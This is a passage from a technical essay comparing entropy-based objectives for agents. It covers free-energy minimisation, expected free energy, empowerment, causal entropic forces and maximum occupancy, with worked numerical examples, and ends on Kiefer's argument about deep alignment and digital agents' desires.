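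They also say that the opportunity to visit new states increases the value of the current one. A short calculation supports this for an agent that can bring about any outcome in a set $R$ and can randomise among them. The agent minimises its divergence by choosing each outcome in proportion to its preference probability. The minimum is $-\ln p(R)$, where $p(R)$ is the total preference probability of the set. Suppose the preferences for three outcomes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the agent can reach only the first, its divergence is 0.357 nats. Adding the second lowers the divergence to 0.105, and adding the third lowers it to zero, so even the least preferred outcome is worth keeping available. An agent that minimised surprise would gain nothing from the second and third outcomes, because it would never choose them.

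For the same three outcomes, surprise and the divergence give different rankings of the ways of behaving, although Schwartenbeck and colleagues treat minimising one as equivalent to minimising the other. All values are in nats.

| What the agent does | Outcome entropy | Average surprisal | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first outcome | 0 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Matches its preferences | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0 |
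| Takes each outcome a third of the time | 1.099 | 1.423 | 0.324 |

An agent that minimises surprise always takes its favourite outcome, like the hare that did nothing but graze. An agent that minimises the divergence takes a different outcome three times in ten. If it had to choose between getting its favourite for certain and having an equal chance of each of the three outcomes, it would narrowly prefer the equal chance, even though it would then get its least preferred outcome a third of the time.

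### Noise and information

In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) name the two aims. An agent with an "evidence objective" maximises the average log preference of its outcomes, which is the same as minimising average surprisal. An agent with a "divergence objective" tries to match its predicted outcomes to its preferences. The first agent does better with a narrower spread of predicted outcomes if divergence is held fixed, while the second does better with a broader spread if average surprisal is held fixed.

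Millidge and colleagues illustrate this with preferences that have two peaks, one at 1 and one at 4. The evidence objective concentrated the predicted outcomes in a very sharp spike at the highest point of the preferences, while the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost exactly. The two objectives give the same result when the preferences have a single sharp peak, so the entropy term matters little for an agent that wants only one thing. They add that a divergence objective might explain why people often spread their choices when always taking the best option would bring more reward.

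Their main interest is curiosity, which they trace to the entropy term. Outcome entropy has two parts:

$$H\big[q(o\mid\pi)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[p(o\mid s)]\big]+\text{expected information gain}$$

(Their printed equation has a minus sign before both parts, which must be a slip, since the entropy of discrete outcomes can't be negative.) The first part is the uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the hidden state were known. The second is the average amount by which the observation will shift the agent's belief about the hidden state. An agent can therefore raise its outcome entropy by seeking information. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) goes further and calls divergence objectives necessary for this kind of exploration to emerge. But an agent can raise its outcome entropy just as well by seeking noise,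 such as television static, because a nat of noise adds as much entropy as a nat of information.

Expected free energy, the score that active inference uses for policies, deals with noise by means of a second term:

$$G(\pi)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p(o)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[p(o\mid s)]\big]$$

The divergence has the name "risk", and the other term is "ambiguity". Ambiguity is the noisy part of outcome entropy, so adding it cancels whatever a policy gained from noise. With the two parts of outcome entropy put in, the score becomes

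$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[-\ln p(o)\big]-\text{expected information gain}$$

Expected free energy is therefore average surprisal minus the information the agent expects to gain. In the earlier example, only the two separate patches of food offered any such information, so the hare preferred them to the mixed meadow.

### Does the entropy follow from the free-energy principle?

A defender of the free-energy principle might accept all this and say that the principle requires the discount for information. *Curious Inferences*, a reply by Seth, Millidge and colleagues to critics who had revived the dark-room problem, says that the terms that promote exploration "arise naturally" from the mathematics once an agent plans over long sequences of actions. The argument is that agents must minimise free energy in the long run, so they must minimise expected free energy, which includes the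 information gain.

Three of the letter's four authors examined the middle step of that argument in the same year. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, ask what one gets by simply extending variational free energy into the future and averaging it over the observations that the agent predicts:

$$\bar F(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s\mid\pi)}\big[\ln q(s\mid o)-\ln p(o,s)\big]$$

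Here $q(s\mid o)$ is the belief the agent would hold after an observation. Expected free energy has the same form, but uses $q(s\mid\pi)$, the belief from before the observation. This makes it lower than $\bar F$ by exactly the expected information gain. For example, suppose a hare thinks a fox is as likely to be present as not, and could listen for a rustle as reliable as the earlier one. Listening would gain it 0.193 nats on average, so the expected free energy of listening is 0.193 nats lower than $\bar F$.

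The averaging does not require us to subtract the information gain, and if we don't, the agent has no preference for exploring. Variational free energy includes complexity, so, other things being equal, a policy scores worse if the agent expects it to change the agent's beliefs. Millidge and colleagues conclude that exploration "does not directly follow from free energy minimization into the future". The letter is right that curiosity follows from expected free energy without anyone adding it separately, but someone has to choose expected free energy over $\bar F$ first. Millidge and colleagues propose starting instead from the divergence between predicted and desired futures, and they call the resulting score the free energy of the expected future.

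Kenny works out $\bar F$ without any of the usual approximations and finds

$$\bar F=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big)+H\big[q(o)\big]$$

So minimising the average of future variational free energy penalises outcome entropy. For an agent that can see its outcomes directly, $\bar F$ is average surprisal, which for the three outcomes above is 0.357 nats for always taking the favourite and 0.802 for matching. Kenny prefers to minimise the divergence alone, so he subtracts the outcome entropy. He calls this term an "entropy regularizer", describes it as a guard against overconfident predictions, and says that only experiments can determine whether it is useful. He wants to minimise a divergence largely for practical reasons, because the standard algorithms of variational inference are guaranteed to lower a divergence at each step and would need replacing for anything else.

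Kenny also criticises the usual derivation of expected free energy. It treats the belief after an observation as roughly equal to the belief before it, and the agent's model as roughly equal to the product of that belief and the agent's preferences. If both approximations held exactly, states and observations would be independent, and the information-gain term, which is why people value the result, would be zero. In his own derivation of an agent's beliefs about policies, the regulariser has the same value for every policy, so it doesn't affect which one the agent selects. We therefore can't assume that an entropy term in the objective will always push an agent towards varied outcomes.

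*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) sorts the versions in the literature into four formulas. The two given above, risk plus ambiguity and average surprisal minus information gain, are equal. The other two replace the risk over observations with a risk over hidden states. One is this new risk plus ambiguity, and the other is an expected energy minus the entropy of the states the agent predicts. These two are also equal, and they are never lower than the first two, provided that the agent's preferences link states to observations in the same way as its model does.

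They connect the last formula with options, writing that its entropy term favours a policy that "keeps our options open by allowing us to reach a wide variety of states". They know of a published justification for the formulas about states, but none for the formulas about observations beyond their intuitive appeal. However, starting from risk over observations can recover all four formulas, while starting from risk over states can recover only two. The published justification also assumes that the agent aims for its future states to match its preferred distribution, so it can't explain why an agent that only wanted low surprise would come to care about variety.

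Preferences over states and over observations can also conflict. In a revised version of the paper, Champion and colleagues consider two states and an observation that matches the state 60 per cent of the time. An agent that preferred one of the observations with probability 0.8 would need preferences of 2 and −1 for the two states, which can't be probabilities. The preferred probability of each observation would have to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. When each state produces a different observation, the conflict disappears and all four formulas give the same number.

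### A machine, a screen and four doors

Champion and colleagues' phrase "allowing us to reach" suggests that the agent has a choice, but an entropy doesn't record where the variety came from. Suppose a guest in a strange house would be equally happy to see a red, a blue, a green or a yellow room, so that her preferences give each colour a probability of 1/4. Three things might be on offer in the corridor:

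- A machine carries her to one of the four rooms at random, and she sees which room she is in.
- A screen shows one of the four colours at random while she stays where she is. The colour depends on nothing else in the house.
- Four doors lead to the four rooms, and she knows which is which.

The machine gives her a predicted distribution of 1/4 for each colour. This matches her preferences, so the risk is zero. She can also tell from the colour which room she is in, so there is no ambiguity. The screen has no risk either, but its ambiguity is $\ln 4$, or 1.386 nats, because she can't predict the colour even though she knows her state (in the corridor, facing a screen). If she chooses the red door, she will certainly see red, so the risk is 1.386 nats and there is no ambiguity. The same is true of each of the other doors.

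To measure her choice, we need empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, borrowing the idea of channel capacity from the theory of communication. The capacity of a telephone line is the most information that a sender can get through it. For empowerment, the agent's actions are the signals and its own later observations are what arrives at the other end. As Kiefer writes it, with $A$ for the actions and $O$ for the later observation,

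$$\mathcal{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;O)=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(O)-H(O\mid A)\big]$$

$I(A;O)$ is the mutual information, the average amount that knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation. With the doors, she maximises it by choosing each one equally often. The colour then has an entropy of 1.386 nats, and none of it remains once we know which door she chose, so her empowerment is 1.386 nats. The machine produces equally varied colours, but knowing that she used it doesn't help to predict which one she will see, so her empowerment is zero, as it is with the screen.

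| What is on offer | KL divergence | Expected free energy | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen of noise | 0 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Four doors (first two scores are for any one door) | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

Lower is better in the first two columns and higher is better in the third. By divergence alone, the machine and the screen are equally good and every door is worse. Expected free energy ranks the machine first and the screen level with the doors. Neither measure favours letting the agent choose the outcome over leaving it to chance.

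The guest learns 1.386 nats about where she is, but only because the machine made her location uncertain. She knows no more about the house than if she had walked through the red door. The machine's expected free energy is still reduced by the full information gain, because that gain concerns the agent's future state, and a policy can create the uncertainty that it then resolves.

She could try to match the machine by tossing two coins in her head to choose a door. If we treat this as one policy, it has the same predicted outcomes and scores as the machine. She only ties with the machine, and she does so by leaving her choice to chance. With unequal preferences, the results are stranger. If she preferred the red, blue and green rooms with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a lottery with those odds would score zero on both measures, while walking into the red room, her favourite, would score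 0.357.

Empowerment concerns what an agent could do, which *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes as what it "may (but not necessarily)" change in its environment. The maximum in the formula requires using the doors equally often, but *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that this distribution of actions differs from how an empowerment-driven agent behaves. Such an agent uses the empowerment value to decide where to go. In a world without chance, according to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), it heads for the state from which it can reach the most future states within a fixed number of actions. It would walk towards the corridor with four doors but need not open any of them.

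### Adding the entropy of policies

So far, each door has had its own score, as if the others weren't there. In a variant called generalised free energy, the agent instead minimises one quantity over its whole distribution of policies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\pi)}\big[G(\pi)\big]-H\big[q(\pi)\big]$$

The second term is policy entropy. Kiefer uses this formula to answer Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, who argued that an agent that minimises expected free energy always settles on a single policy. In his view, a policy is another hidden variable, and inference should leave the distribution over policies as spread out as the constraints allow.

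If the guest has only the four doors, the total is lowest when each has a probability of 1/4. The average expected free energy is still 1.386 nats, but the policy entropy is also 1.386 nats. Subtracting it leaves a total of zero, so the four doors together now have the same score as the machine.

This can make an agent keep its options open over time. Suppose the corridor forks, with one door on the left, to the red room, and four on the right, to rooms of each colour. Each of the five policies has an expected free energy of 1.386 nats, so the guest gives each a probability of 1/5 and turns right 80 per cent of the time. If she instead scored each policy separately and picked the best, all five would tie and she would have no reason to favour the right.

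However, she would also turn right 80 per cent of the time if all four doors there led to the red room, because policy entropy depends on the number of ways of acting, whether or not they lead to different places.

| Policies available | Average expected free energy | Policy entropy | Generalised free energy | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random machine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Screen of noise | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 | 0 |
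| Four doors to four rooms | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Four doors to the red room | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |

Policy entropy is the sum of the information that the policy carries about the outcome and the uncertainty about the policy that remains after the outcome is seen. Only the information relates to the agent's options. If all the doors lead to the red room, an observer who finds the guest there can't tell which door she used, so all 1.386 nats of policy entropy are remaining uncertainty.

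The same example tests the claim that empowerment is a special case of active inference when all policies are equally risky. Kiefer quotes this claim from the appendix to a 2021 paper by Friston and colleagues. The four doors to the red room each have a risk of 1.386 nats and no ambiguity, so an active-inference agent can only maximise policy entropy, which it does by spreading its choices across the doors. But because all four doors lead to the same room, its empowerment is zero however it chooses.

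Kiefer's own argument for the connection has a related gap. At the crucial point, he writes the mutual information between policies and observations as the entropy of the policies minus the entropy of the observations given the policy. This mixes the two correct forms, $H(O) - H(O\mid A)$ and $H(A) - H(A\mid O)$, which he gives when he introduces empowerment. For the four red doors, the mixed version gives 1.386 nats, but the mutual information is zero. The mixed version is correct when policies and observations have the same entropy, as with four doors to four rooms. So the special case exists, but it requires the policies to lead to suitably different outcomes as well as to be equally risky.

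We could repair the score by subtracting the mutual information in place of the policy entropy. For policies without ambiguity, there is then a neat identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p(o)\big)\Big]-I(\pi;o)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o)\,\|\,p(o)\big)$$

where $q(o)$ is the overall distribution of outcomes when the agent follows its various policies as often as it intends. The four red doors now get a score of 1.386 and the four doors to different rooms get zero, as they should. But the machine gets zero as well. No score that depends only on the overall distribution of outcomes can separate choice from chance, because that distribution is the same in both cases.

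### Options an agent doesn't know about

The guest knew where each door led. Suppose now that the doors are unmarked and she considers all 24 ways of matching doors to rooms equally likely. Her empowerment then depends on which probabilities we use. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on measuring agency in AI systems, calls it objective empowerment when it is calculated from the environment's actual probabilities. For the guest this is still 1.386 nats, because each door leads to a different room. Under her own beliefs, each colour has probability 1/4 whichever door she chooses, so her subjective empowerment is zero.

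If she finds a floor plan, she gains $\ln 24$, or 3.18 nats, of information about the layout of the house, and her subjective empowerment rises from zero to 1.386 nats. This illustrates the main hypothesis of *Active Inference*, that actions which reduce uncertainty lead to states of higher empowerment. The paper concludes that an agent does not need empowerment as a separate goal, because minimising free energy already leads it to form accurate beliefs and to act in ways that preserve its capacity to form them.

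This is the best argument for the claim that free-energy minimisation keeps options open, since an agent can't use an option it doesn't know about. But it depends on what the information is about. Learning from a visitors' book which of 24 equally likely people last slept in the house would also give the guest 3.18 nats. If her model includes that question, the book and the floor plan lower expected free energy by the same amount, but the book adds nothing to what she can do. Curiosity will raise an agent's empowerment if most of what it can find out bears on what it can do, which depends on its world and its model.

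Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also define empowerment for an agent with uncertain beliefs, as the capacity from a whole sequence of actions to the observation at the end. This definition doesn't account for what the agent might observe on the way. Under it, a guest with a floor plan in her pocket would have no empowerment over the rooms until she had read the plan, because a fixed sequence such as "read the plan, then take the second door" still leads to an unknown colour. The plan is useful because she can choose the door after reading it. The calculation also requires a lot of computation, because the number of sequences is the number of available actions raised to the power of the number of steps. Four actions over ten steps give more than a million sequences.

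### Which entropy does an option need?

An agent has options only if different choices lead to different outcomes. Measuring this takes both the entropy of outcomes over everything the agent might do, $H(O)$, and the entropy of outcomes that remains after the agent has chosen, $H(O\mid A)$. The first minus the second is the mutual information between actions and outcomes, which is $1.386 - 1.386 = 0$ for the machine and $1.386 - 0 = 1.386$ for the four doors. Outcome entropy alone can't distinguish these cases, because $H(O)$ is 1.386 in both.

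If only the agent's choice affects the outcome, Schwartenbeck and colleagues' outcome entropy term measures the options the agent uses. A guest who takes the red, blue and green doors with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an outcome entropy of 0.802 nats, all of which comes from her own choices. The options she has are still worth 1.386 nats, even if she always goes to the red room. *Active Inference* makes a similar distinction, and notes that an agent has fewer available choices, and less empowerment, once it has an objective or particular preferences. A person who keeps a spare key usually cares more about being able to use it than about using it, so empowerment is closer to the ordinary meaning of "keeping options open".

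Unlike the free-energy scores, empowerment does not depend on whether the outcomes are good. An agent with four doors leading to four smoke-filled rooms would still have an empowerment of 1.386 nats. An agent that minimises generalised free energy weighs its options by preference, so it will give up several poor options for one good one. If the left-hand corridor led only to a room that the guest preferred with probability 0.7, and the right-hand corridor led to three rooms that she preferred with probability 0.1 each, she would turn left 70 per cent of the time, whereas an agent that maximised only empowerment would always turn right.

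Thermodynamic entropy can't replace either half of the difference. Suppose turning a key in one of the house's old locks takes a joule of work, all of which friction turns into heat at 300 kelvin. If someone locks three of the four doors, the thermodynamic entropy of the house rises by 0.01 joules per kelvin, and the guest has only one door she can use, so her empowerment is zero. Unlocking the three doors raises the thermodynamic entropy by another 0.01 joules per kelvin and lets her reach all four rooms again.

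## Do agents built to maximise entropy maximise a physical quantity?

Researchers have built simulated agents whose only goal is to raise an entropy, and some describe the result as thermodynamics. In each case, though, the entropy is that of a probability distribution over the agent's possible futures or choices, not the thermodynamic entropy of its body or surroundings. One can rise while the other falls.

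### A force towards many futures

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules can coil up in far more ways than they can lie straight. Physicists call this pull an entropic force and write it as

$$F = T\,\nabla S(X)$$

where $X$ is a large-scale state, such as the length of the band, and $\nabla S$ is how steeply the entropy rises as that state changes.

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, replaced the entropy of the present state with the entropy of the paths that a system might take from it. A path $x(t)$ is a full history of positions and momenta from now until a time $\tau$ ahead, called the horizon. They define the causal path entropy as

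$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B\int \Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\ln \Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\,\mathcal{D}x(t)$$

where the integral covers every path that starts from the present state $x(0)$. The causal entropic force is then

$$F = T_c\,\nabla S_c(X,\tau)$$

The "causal path temperature" $T_c$ sets the strength of the force, which pushes a system towards states from which its future could be more varied. The force vanishes if the horizon is zero or if the dynamics are the same everywhere. It also vanishes if the system and its surroundings are deterministic, because then only one path is possible.

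In a simple version, a walker is on a line of five cells. At each step it moves left or right with equal probability, except at an end cell, where it can only move inwards. The entropy of its path depends on where it starts.

| Starting cell | Horizon of one step | Horizon of two steps |
|---|---|---|
| End | 0 | 0.693 |
| Next to the end | 0.693 | 1.040 |
| Middle | 0.693 | 1.386 |

With a horizon of one step, the force would push the walker out of an end cell and no further, but with two steps it would push the walker to the middle.

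Wissner-Gross and Freer applied their force to four simulated mechanical systems. In the first, a particle in a two-dimensional box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. In the second, a pole hung from a cart. The force acted only on the cart, but the cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. From that position, the cart could easily swing the pole to any other angle.

The other two systems imitate puzzles that researchers have set for chimpanzees, crows and elephants. In the tool-use puzzle, one disc stood for an animal, and an object was stuck in a tube too narrow for that disc. The disc knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which freed the object. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments each had a handle on one end of a string. Pushing down on both handles together pulled on an object much harder than pushing on one. The discs lined up and pushed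 at the same time, although each was responding to its own force.

These results are striking because nobody programmed the discs to obtain the objects. But the force on each disc depended on the diversity of paths of the whole system, and the researchers had included the trapped object's paths, so freeing the object raised the entropy. The calculation also used the correct laws of motion for every disc, whereas a crow has to learn how objects move.

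### Does the force come from thermodynamics?

Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that their results point to a general thermodynamic model of adaptive behaviour. Their formula contains Boltzmann's constant and a temperature, so the force has the right units. In their simulations, however, they calculated the direction in which path entropy rises and added a force in that direction to the parts of the system they had selected. A stretched rubber band pulls back without anyone adding a force to the equations for its molecules.

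$T_c$ is a parameter that the modeller chooses, not a temperature that a thermometer could measure. The simulated surroundings have their own temperature, $T_r$, and the strength of the push depends on the ratio $T_c/T_r$. Interesting behaviour appeared only when $k_BT_c$ was larger than the typical energy of the system, such as the energy needed to lift the pole. The horizon also had to be longer than the system's typical timescale, which for the pole is the time it takes to swing through a semicircle.

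Without the causal force, thermal motion would eventually make the particle equally likely to be anywhere in the box. Suppose the force instead keeps it within the central quarter, where its path entropy is greatest. Its thermodynamic entropy is then lower by $k_B\ln 4$, or $1.9\times10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, and confining it there at 300 kelvin takes at least $5.7\times10^{-21}$ joules of work.

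The force also depends on how the modeller treats the walls. If the walker on the line stays where it is whenever it tries to step through a wall, every cell has two equally probable next positions. The two-step entropy is then 1.386 nats everywhere, and the force disappears even though the line is the same length. The physicist Hilbert Kappen raised a related objection in a comment on the paper later in 2013, arguing that if the noise is equally strong everywhere and time passes in discrete steps, the causal entropy doesn't depend on the state and the force is zero. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation, the walls matter because any path that leaves the permitted region has zero probability.

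They also suggest that a real agent could use the idea by learning a model of its world, sampling imagined futures from the model, and moving towards the states that offer the most variety. Such an agent would act on the entropy of the paths its model predicts, whether or not the model is right. If the walker's model left out the wall on the left, the walker would calculate 1.386 nats for both the cell next to that wall and the middle cell, and would have no reason to move away from the wall.

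### Occupying paths of actions and states

The maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, rewards an agent for the variety of the paths it actually takes. For a path of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, the reward is

$$R=-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\ln\Big[\pi(a_t\mid s_t)^{\alpha}\;p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)^{\beta}\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability with which the agent chooses an action, and $p$ is the probability that the action leads to the next state. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The weight $\alpha$ rewards improbable actions and the weight $\beta$ rewards improbable results. On average, each step contributes

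$$\alpha\,H(A\mid s_t)+\beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)$$

before discounting. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that path entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets a few conditions. The gain from taking a path must fall smoothly as the path becomes more probable, and the occupancy of a path must be the sum of the occupancies of its parts.

With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, an agent that can always choose freely among $k$ actions has a value of $\ln k/(1-\gamma)$. For nine actions and $\gamma=0.9$, that is 21.97 nats. A dead agent has only one action, staying put, so its value is $\ln 1/(1-\gamma)=0$. The agent therefore avoids death even though it gets no reward for being alive.

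However, this value depends on how the modeller lists the actions. If the modeller gave the dead agent two names for staying put, death would be worth 6.93 nats. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also consider an agent that scores its choices by their KL divergence from a uniform choice, which means subtracting the logarithm of the number of available actions from the action entropy. That agent can do no better than a random walk, and it ignores danger. The occupancy agent thus avoids death because a living agent has more actions to choose from than a dead one.

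In their first simulation, agents moved around a grid of four rooms, each with a little food in one corner, and used one unit of energy at every step. The occupancy agent, with $\beta=0$, visited all four rooms and went straight to food when its energy was low. Another agent sought food as a reward and made enough random moves to survive as long as the occupancy agent. It spent most of its time near one food source. A third agent moved entirely at random and died before exploring much of the grid.

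In another simulation, a mouse had to get past a cat to reach food. The occupancy mouse lured the cat around an obstacle, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin without being rewarded for it. When the researchers made it need food, it walked directly to the food before it began to wander.

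Raising $\beta$ makes an agent value unpredictable results as well as varied actions. In one version of the grid, actions in one room moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a higher $\beta$ spent more time in that room, while those that gave more weight to the future spent less, because they couldn't reliably get food there. In another simulation, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. With $\beta=0$ it left the fence open about half the time, and with $\beta=1$ nearly always.

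Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call the second result a basic form of altruism. But the agent would open the fence just as readily for a mechanical toy that moved at random, because only the toy's unpredictability would count.

"Maximise path entropy" can mean quite different things, as in the two cart-and-pole experiments. Wissner-Gross and Freer's cart balanced the pole upright. The occupancy agent kept swinging it from side to side, even though it would "die" if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees. The set-ups differ, but so do the goals. The causal entropic force moves a system towards states from which many paths are possible, while the occupancy agent takes varied paths. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that causal-entropy methods keep agents near such states without producing diverse behaviour.

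Neither the goal of an occupancy agent nor that of an agent built only to get food requires a particular amount of heat. A computer that uses 50 watts in a room at 300 kelvin raises the room's thermodynamic entropy by 600 joules per kelvin in an hour, whichever agent it simulates.

### Occupancy against empowerment and free energy

*Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramírez-Ruiz, 2023) compares three kinds of agent in a grid world and on a cart with a pole. One maximised occupancy, one maximised empowerment, and one followed the free-energy principle. All three could observe everything in their worlds. The occupancy agent kept varying its behaviour, while the other two settled into a small set of states and actions.

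The maximum occupancy paper reports a similar comparison. In the grid, the empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. On the cart, it held the pole upright because small pushes make the most difference there. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also prove that the best policy for minimising expected free energy is deterministic unless there are ties. In a deterministic world with an unlimited, discounted future, their free-energy agent is equivalent to one that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive.

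Kiefer objects that full observation disables part of the free-energy agent's goal, because the penalty for ambiguous observations is zero for every policy if the agent can always see the state exactly. He also notes that the main occupancy experiments used $\beta=0$, so those agents maximised only the entropy of their actions.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote have since answered the objection about observation, at least partly. In their grid, an agent can tell whether a corner contains food only by going there. They also let the active-inference agent choose at random, with a parameter $d$ that controls how strongly it favours actions with lower expected free energy. As they raised $d$ from 0.5 to 10, the entropy of the positions the agent visited fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, and it lived longer. (Visiting all 25 cells equally often would give 3.2 nats.) At $d=0.8$, it had similar policy entropy to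 the occupancy agent and survived about as long, but travelled between the corners only 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with the occupancy agent's 13.3.

So an agent can choose its moves at random and still not go far, and full observation can't be the whole reason free-energy agents stay near home. But Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's model of observation may favour the occupancy agent. Away from a food corner, the agent receives a random "yes" or "no" about whether there is food in that corner. Each random signal adds $\ln 2$ nats of ambiguity, so a step in the open has 1.386 nats of ambiguity, while a step on a food source has 0.693. If the agent received no signal away from the food, it would know just as little, but the ambiguity would be zero everywhere, and the free-energy agent would lose one of its reasons for staying near the food. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from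 the need to eat.

### Entropy under constraints

Kiefer argues that these theories are less opposed than the experiments suggest, because all of them involve maximising entropy under constraints. In his view, they differ mainly in what the constraints are and whether they are explicit. The following table shows how this applies to each theory.

| Theory | What the entropy is about | Constraint |
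|---|---|---|
| Causal entropic force | Paths the system might take from its present state | The present state and the laws of motion |
| Empowerment | Outcomes the agent could bring about | Outcomes must depend on actions |
| Active inference | Beliefs and, in some versions, policies | Fit to a generative model that includes preferences |
| Maximum occupancy | The agent's actions and, if $\beta>0$, their results | The agent must remain able to act |

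Kiefer regards the last constraint as an unstated version of the one in active inference. He says occupancy agents behave intelligently only because their models already assume that the agent will continue to exist as something separate from its surroundings. His argument is theoretical and sets aside the existing experiments. Like Moreno-Bote, he has a stake in the matter, because the company VERSES employed him and funded the work.

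The table fairly summarises how the theories resemble one another, but they aren't equivalent, because each row concerns a different distribution. Knowing only that an agent "maximises entropy under constraints" isn't enough to tell whether it will balance a pole or swing it about.

Kiefer also claims that all agents maximise occupancy on the longest timescale, because the universe is heading for thermal equilibrium. He says that the distinction between thermodynamic and informational free energy "need not concern us here". But the distinction is crucial here, because at equilibrium no agents are left to choose among actions, so occupancy is zero when thermodynamic entropy is greatest.

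### Would an entropy maximiser welcome death?

The same distinction matters for Kiefer's main argument against maximum occupancy. In the simulations, death is a state with zero entropy for the rest of time. In reality, he argues, a dying organism loses the boundary between itself and its surroundings, and its matter moves towards equilibrium, which has much higher entropy. An agent that really maximised entropy should therefore find death attractive, unless it had a built-in distinction between itself and the world. An early version of the paper stated this without much qualification, but the published version adds that death may still be lower in "agent-caused entropy".

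The hare discussed earlier has a body temperature of 38 °C, and the air around it is at 0 °C. If the hare dies and cools to air temperature, its body loses about 456,000 joules of heat. The thermodynamic entropy of the body falls by about 1,560 joules per kelvin as it cools, and that of the air rises by about 1,670, so the total rises by about 110 joules per kelvin. A living hare that gives off 10 watts adds about 3,200 joules per kelvin to the entropy of the air in a day.

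| Quantity | If the hare lives another day | If the hare dies and cools |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic entropy of its body | Roughly constant | Falls by about 1,560 J/K |
| Thermodynamic entropy of body and air together | Rises by about 3,200 J/K | Rises by about 110 J/K |
| Entropy of its future actions, with nine always available and $\gamma=0.9$ | 21.97 nats | 0 |

These figures include only heat, not decay, which is slow in the cold. Over a day, an agent trying to produce the most thermodynamic entropy would do better to stay alive. Kiefer himself mentions a theory that complex life arises because it speeds up the dissipation of free energy. Over years the comparison is less clear, because the dead hare would rot, and so would the grass it would have eaten. Whether such an agent would prefer to die depends on which matter it counts and how far ahead it looks.

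The argument works better against an occupancy agent that values state entropy. Suppose $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and the modeller describes a dead body as moving at every step to one of 100 equally probable states of decay. Death is then worth 46.05 nats, while a life with nine actions, each with a deterministic result, is worth only 21.97, so the agent should choose to die. To prevent this, the modeller has to leave the states of decay out of the description, lower $\beta$ below about 0.48, or set the value of death to zero. So survival isn't simply a consequence of maximising entropy for an agent that values both actions and states.

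None of this applies when $\beta=0$, the setting in most of the experiments. The decaying body isn't choosing anything, so its action entropy is zero, however chaotic the decay. A defender can say that the theory was always about an agent's choices, and that discussing choices requires saying which events are the agent's actions. Active inference needs a boundary between agent and world for the same reason.

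Kiefer is therefore right that the models assume an agent, but assuming an agent doesn't impose the "model-evidence constraint" he says is hidden in them. To maximise model evidence, an agent must compare its observations with what its model leads it to expect. An occupancy agent needs a list of its actions and a forecast of their effects, but it doesn't have to prefer any observation to another. It seeks food because starvation would leave it with only one action.

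### Does real motivation need heat?

In a later essay, Kiefer proposes a case in which an agent's drive to maximise entropy would be physical. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, asks what it would take for an artificial agent to value anything at all, as well as to behave as if it shared human values. His answer is that its own thermodynamics must drive its choices. The argument runs roughly as follows:

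1. Knowledge constrains what a system does, while desire sets it in motion from within.
2. In living things, what sets them in motion is the physical tendency of entropy to rise, and the structure of the body and brain directs it.
3. An agent therefore has real desires only if its thermodynamics directly implements its thinking, so that random variation in its physical parts is also variation in its beliefs and goals.
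4. A digital computer has to suppress such variation, because its program would fail if its transistors fluctuated too much.
5. Agents that exist only as programs on digital computers therefore have no real desires.

Kiefer compares a living thing to a campfire, which grows by itself once someone has arranged the wood and lit it, and a digital computer to a sign with letters made of fire. The fire keeps burning, but the sign's message depends only on the shape of the letters, so anything else that glowed could replace the fire.

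Kiefer anticipates the complaint that his idea of an agent excludes nothing, since every computer chip has fluctuations too and he counts even a fire as a minimal form of life. He replies that the fluctuations in a chip don't combine into anything at the scale of the simulated agent, whereas those in a living body combine into larger patterns that shape what the whole animal does. His reply depends on evidence about how organisms work, and he cites simulations of groups of simple agents and a study of embryos that withstand disruption better together than alone. He says the general theory of how such higher-level control emerges is still at an early stage.

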